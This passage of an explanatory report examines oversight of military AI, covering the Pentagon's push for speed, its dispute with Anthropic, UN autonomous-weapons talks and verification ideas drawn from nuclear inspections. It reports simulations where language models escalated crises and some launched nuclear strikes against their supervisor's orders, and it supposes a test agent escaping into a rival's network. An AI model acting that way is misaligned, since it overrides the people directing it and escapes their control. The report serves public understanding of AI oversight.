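### The case for speed

Officials have a serious argument for accepting less scrutiny. Soldiers have to fight with the old system while they wait for a new one, and an enemy that adopts AI sooner may gain an advantage that leads to more deaths than a faulty program would. In January 2026, Hegseth said that military AI would be a race in which moving too slowly was riskier than "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the effects of AI that doesn't behave quite as its users intend. Two months earlier, he had said that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" for weapons in general.

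The department's January 2026 AI strategy follows this reasoning. It calls for an "AI first" fighting force, sets new timelines and directs officials to measure how much new AI helps the mission. It also redefines Responsible AI, which now calls for models without supplier restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. The original policy also aimed to speed up adoption, but on the theory that forces adopt a tool faster when they have evidence it works.

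The Pentagon moved its AI office under the head of research as part of the same push. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the reorganization created "a great opportunity for us to move much more quickly". The office had previously reported to the deputy secretary, and some analysts feared the change would sideline it.

Whether delaying a system for more testing saves lives overall depends on the system. Suppose a new defence against drones would save two soldiers a month, so that 12 would die during six more months of testing. Suppose also that the tests have a 10 percent chance of finding a defect that would otherwise kill 50 people. The tests would then save five lives on average, fewer than the delay would lose, and the Pentagon should field the system now. If the defect would kill 500 people, the tests would save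 50 lives on average, and the Pentagon should wait.

Nobody knows these numbers precisely before testing, and a smaller test office will give the department less evidence for estimating them. The argument for speed is much stronger when somebody monitors the system after fielding, because they may catch a defect before it kills 50 people, let alone 500. A department that tests less before deployment should monitor more afterwards, so the three "don't know" answers are more worrying than they would be under a slower policy.

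Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, said in a letter of 21 September that they were concerned Pentagon officials had put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times.

### Proposals for the 2027 defence act

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year to set policy for the armed forces. The bills for 2027 include proposals on reporting AI incidents and on human responsibility for the use of force. These proposals will bind the Pentagon only if the House and Senate agree on one text and the President signs it.

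A duty to report incidents would help most with failures someone has already recognised, such as the Minab strike. To find unrecognised failures, Congress would also need to require outside reviews of ordinary uses of AI.

A rule that makes a human responsible for the use of force would not by itself prevent approvals as hasty as the 20-second checks of targets selected by Lavender. It would come closer to ensuring human control if it also required the software to show its evidence and gave the officer time to examine it.

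### Anthropic and the limits of a supplier's veto

In 2026 Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's suppliers, tried to limit how the department could use the company's AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

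In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

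The Pentagon argued that a model with built-in restrictions might refuse an order or shut down during an operation and cost lives. It had some evidence for this. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said one possible operation would break its terms. The department's side also has a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a government that misuses AI but have no say in the terms a company writes.

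Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance would violate basic rights. It said the government was punishing it for its opinions and that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It had also stated its restrictions openly, which suggests it did not intend sabotage.

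Hegseth had used two different laws, so the company sued in two courts, with opposite results.

| | San Francisco | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Ruling | August: designation unlawful, and retaliation for the company's views | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge thought so |

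The Washington judges said that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

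On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

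Whoever wins, the dispute suggests that a supplier is a poor substitute for an outside overseer. Anthropic knew its model better than any inspector could, but the Pentagon chose the company, paid it and could replace it with a competitor that accepted the new wording. Anthropic's limits also reflected one company's judgement, and another supplier might set different ones or drop them to win a contract.

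A supplier may also see very little of what happens after delivery. During the case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after the department deployed it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. A company that cannot reach a model on a classified network probably can't monitor it there either, so it could forbid a use and never learn that it had happened.

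Suppliers could still help other overseers a great deal by giving the test office or GAO details of each model version, the conditions in which it tends to fail and the errors they have found since delivery. The Air Force's complaint about opaque models suggests that some suppliers don't share enough of this information now. A contract could require them to share it, and could protect a company from losing work because it reported a problem. Without such protection, a supplier that has watched the Pentagon blacklist a competitor may prefer not to report problems.

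## Inspection between states: nuclear safeguards and military AI

None of the American checks covers another country's weapons, and a government that worries about a rival's military AI has no right to inspect it. But most states let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports to the United Nations, examine their nuclear material. Before 1991, these inspectors missed a large nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, even though they were technically skilled and independent of the governments they inspected.

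### Correct and complete declarations

Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and it let the IAEA check the nuclear material it declared. About twice a year, inspectors visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to count and measure reactor fuel. In November 1990 they found all the fuel in place.

By then thousands of Iraqis were secretly working to enrich uranium and design a bomb, some of them in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors didn't enter. Iraq was also planning to make a bomb from the declared fuel but had not yet diverted it. The inspectors' report was accurate but gave no warning of this.

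After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. A defector described Iraq's uranium enrichment equipment, and that June inspectors photographed lorries taking it away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by measuring what the state shows them, but to test completeness they have to look for things the state has not declared. The IAEA's agreement with Iraq covered all nuclear material and allowed special inspections at undeclared places, but the agency had never used that power to search for a secret programme.

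In 1992 the IAEA showed that measurements could reveal an incomplete declaration. North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea had stored waste from the separation. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, gave inspectors more information and access. A state that joins must also declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research, its production of parts for enrichment equipment and its exports of such equipment. Inspectors can compare these declarations with one another and with other countries' trade records. They can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of nuclear material. The state may cover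 items or restrict access to protect commercial and military secrets, as long as inspectors can still find out what they came to check.

More than 140 states have brought the Additional Protocol into force. The IAEA will consider concluding that *all* of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has done so. For other states with ordinary safeguards, it reports only on *declared* material. Joining is voluntary, however, and Iran, which had applied the protocol without ratifying it, stopped doing so in 2021.

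Inspectors did much better in Iraq the second time, when they had wide access. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were forgeries. The US and Britain invaded anyway, and American investigators later confirmed that the programme had not restarted.

These successes concern states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The IAEA does not check how safely nuclear-armed states control their weapons, and few governments propose giving up all military AI. Inspectors of military AI would therefore usually have to judge how a permitted system behaves, which is harder than finding a forbidden material.

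### Each state reviews its own weapons

The main legal check on new weapons is a form of self-monitoring. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. (This protocol is unrelated to the IAEA's Additional Protocol.) Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result or disclose that it did a review.

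More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but there is no official register of those that review their weapons. Researchers have generally identified only about 20 with a regular procedure. Others may do reviews in secret or buy weapons that the seller has already reviewed. The US has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

The same protocol provides for an international fact-finding commission, which can investigate alleged serious violations if the states involved accept its role. More than 70 states have accepted in advance, but the commission did not receive its first investigation until 2017, 26 years after its creation. An outside body may rarely be used if it needs the consent of the state accused.

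Newer AI laws exclude military systems. The European Union's AI Act exempts them unless somebody uses them for another purpose, such as policing. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence. Regulators might therefore examine a model that a company sells to the police, but these laws would give them no power to examine the army's copy.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

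Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At the 2021 review conference, a majority wanted to negotiate binding rules. Russia, the US, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking the negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

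A group of government experts then worked for three years, including 30 days of formal meetings, on the elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does. It would prohibit such weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Under the draft, states should also restrict where, for how long and against what kinds of target the weapons operate, and be able to deactivate them in time.

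Under the draft, no outsider would check any of this. States would conduct their own legal reviews and could voluntarily exchange their practices. They would also have to maintain "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents in which the law may have been broken, but a military could not investigate an incident it failed to recognise.

States would have to review an update to an existing weapon only if it had a significant effect on the weapon's targeting or expected results. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to remove the word "significant", fearing that states would interpret it too permissively. Boeing's unreported change to MCAS illustrates the danger of letting whoever makes an update decide whether it is significant.

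Like the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons, the draft would generally not cover programs such as Lavender, because a person approves their selections. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose including AI that advises on lethal force, even when a person makes the final decision.

The experts adopted a revised text on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called it "a monumental result". In his summary, he mentioned human control, accountability and measures to reduce risk, but not outside verification. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

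At the review conference that followed, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some delegations would not even accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

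The agreement is progress compared with 2021, because governments now have a common text and a deadline. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", but regretted that procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. Those disputes suggest that the same forum may struggle to agree on inspections.

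Supporters of a treaty have two ways around the need for consensus. A majority of the convention's members, at least 65 states, could call a negotiating conference, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that 70 members had said by September that they were ready to negotiate, though some may not be willing to call a conference without the major powers. Countries could also write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines and cluster bombs. The US, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties, and a similar one on AI would not give anyone access to their systems.

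### The REAIM summits

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers military AI more broadly, including software that advises commanders. The summits produce voluntary declarations. About 60 governments, including the US and China, supported the first, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number supported the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and neither the US nor China signed.

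The declarations promote testing, training and human responsibility, and encourage governments to share information about their national oversight. They do not create inspectors or give anyone a right to see the evidence.

| Text | Legal force | Who verifies military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Binding on states that joined | Each state, for its own weapons |
| UN experts' elements | Undecided | Each state, judging by the 2025 draft and the chair's summary |
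| REAIM declarations | Voluntary | Each state |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but excludes military uses | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that joined, but excludes defence | Nobody |

### Why software is harder to inspect than a missile

A 1987 treaty between the US and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification succeeded because experts from either side could check physical measurements against an objective standard. They argue that nothing comparable exists for AI.

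An autonomous drone can look identical to one flown by remote control. Some drones can also switch between the two modes, so an inspector can confirm only the mode in use during the inspection. Public information often doesn't show how much a human was involved in an attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

On a test range, observers could cut a drone's link to its operator after launch. If the drone still found and attacked a target that nobody had chosen in advance, the test would show that it could act autonomously. If it flew home, observers could not rule out that capability, because the owner could have switched off the autonomous mode for the test.

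Software is also easy to copy and change. An inspector can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint for a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash, so the inspector can return later and check whether the same program is still on the machine. But a matching hash shows only that the declared program was on that machine at the time of the inspection. The military could run another version on drones it never declared, or load one after the inspector leaves.

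Fujimoto and Benz describe other differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead that of AI. Nuclear weapons also need large physical facilities. They evolved over decades, while an AI system may be out of date before diplomats finish negotiating about it.

Biological weapons may be a closer comparison, because small laboratories can work on them with equipment that also has peaceful uses. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built an enormous weapons programme, which the West learned about in detail only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Governments later drafted rules for inspections, but in 2001 the US rejected them, arguing that they would not catch cheats and would risk exposing commercial and defence secrets. Opponents of AI inspections could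 make the same two arguments.

### Proposals that don't depend on trust alone

Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control, and discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits on weapons. They want AI researchers and arms control experts to work together on better verification methods. Several possible measures have precedents in other fields.

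States could declare certain tests of military AI and invite foreign observers. European countries already do something similar for troop exercises under the Vienna Document. They must announce exercises of at least 9,000 troops 42 days ahead and invite observers to those of 13,000 or more. The document exempts exercises that begin without warning to the troops, and Russia repeatedly used that exemption. A state that chooses which AI tests to declare could likewise show observers only the systems that work.

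Some tests would need no real weapon. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies. Rival states could run such a simulation together without revealing where their forces are, but they would still have to show that their commanders used the same model.

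Shared incident reporting would be easier to start. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their ships, and their navies met every year to discuss incidents. Participants in a debate on military AI hoped for a shared database of incidents, according to heise's *Artificial Intelligence: Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War*. If a test agent escaped into a rival's network, a report could help prevent retaliation. But a military may not want to report a failure that reveals a weakness or killed civilians.

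Computing power is probably the closest thing AI has to uranium. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check whether the snapshots matched the training the owner had declared.

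Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden model. If each of those 1,000 holds a snapshot that reveals this use, inspectors who check 300 declared chips at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. If the 1,000 chips are instead in a building the state never declared, inspectors would not find them even by checking all 100,000 declared chips.

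The remedy would resemble the Additional Protocol. Inspectors would compare the number of chips each state declared with factories' production and export records, and look for unexplained electricity demand. This would work best for very large models. A small model that recognises vehicles from a drone needs far less computing power, so limits on large data centres would do little to control it.

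Inspectors could check records of attacks instead of the weapons. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and decided, and deposit its hash with an outside body. The hash reveals nothing about the contents. If somebody later questioned the attack, the state could show the record to investigators, who could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the record.

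This could have helped settle what staff saw before the Minab strike without giving foreigners live access to an American system. But a hash cannot show that the record was accurate when the state made it, and a state could leave out some attacks. Investigators could partly check for omissions by comparing the number of deposited hashes with the number of strikes known from satellite images and witnesses.

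### The states that prefer national review

At the September meeting, Russia said existing law already covers weapons that use AI and it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that humans must control these weapons, but wanted each state to choose how. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the experts' text sets no new legal standards and should not lead to a binding instrument.

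National reviewers have an advantage because they can see classified test data, question the designers and examine a weapon before anyone else knows it exists. Inspections could also be unfair if a cautious state opened its systems to rivals while a dishonest state declared only harmless systems. Russia also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, which is possible if they identify targets better than people do.

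A state that wants credit for weapons that reduce civilian harm has a reason to let outsiders test whether they do. National review can't reassure a rival state, which doesn't see the evidence and usually doesn't see the result. It also lets each government define adequate human control for itself, so two armies could both report full compliance even if one gives its officers 20 minutes per target and the other gives them 20 seconds.

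Secrecy doesn't have to rule out all foreign inspection. IAEA inspectors already work at sites where some equipment is covered, and the neutron detector identified a missile without revealing how its warhead worked. An AI equivalent would have to let inspectors confirm one narrow fact, such as whether a person approved a particular strike, without exposing the model or its weak points. Sealed attack records come closest, but a state would have to start keeping them before it knew which strikes others would question.
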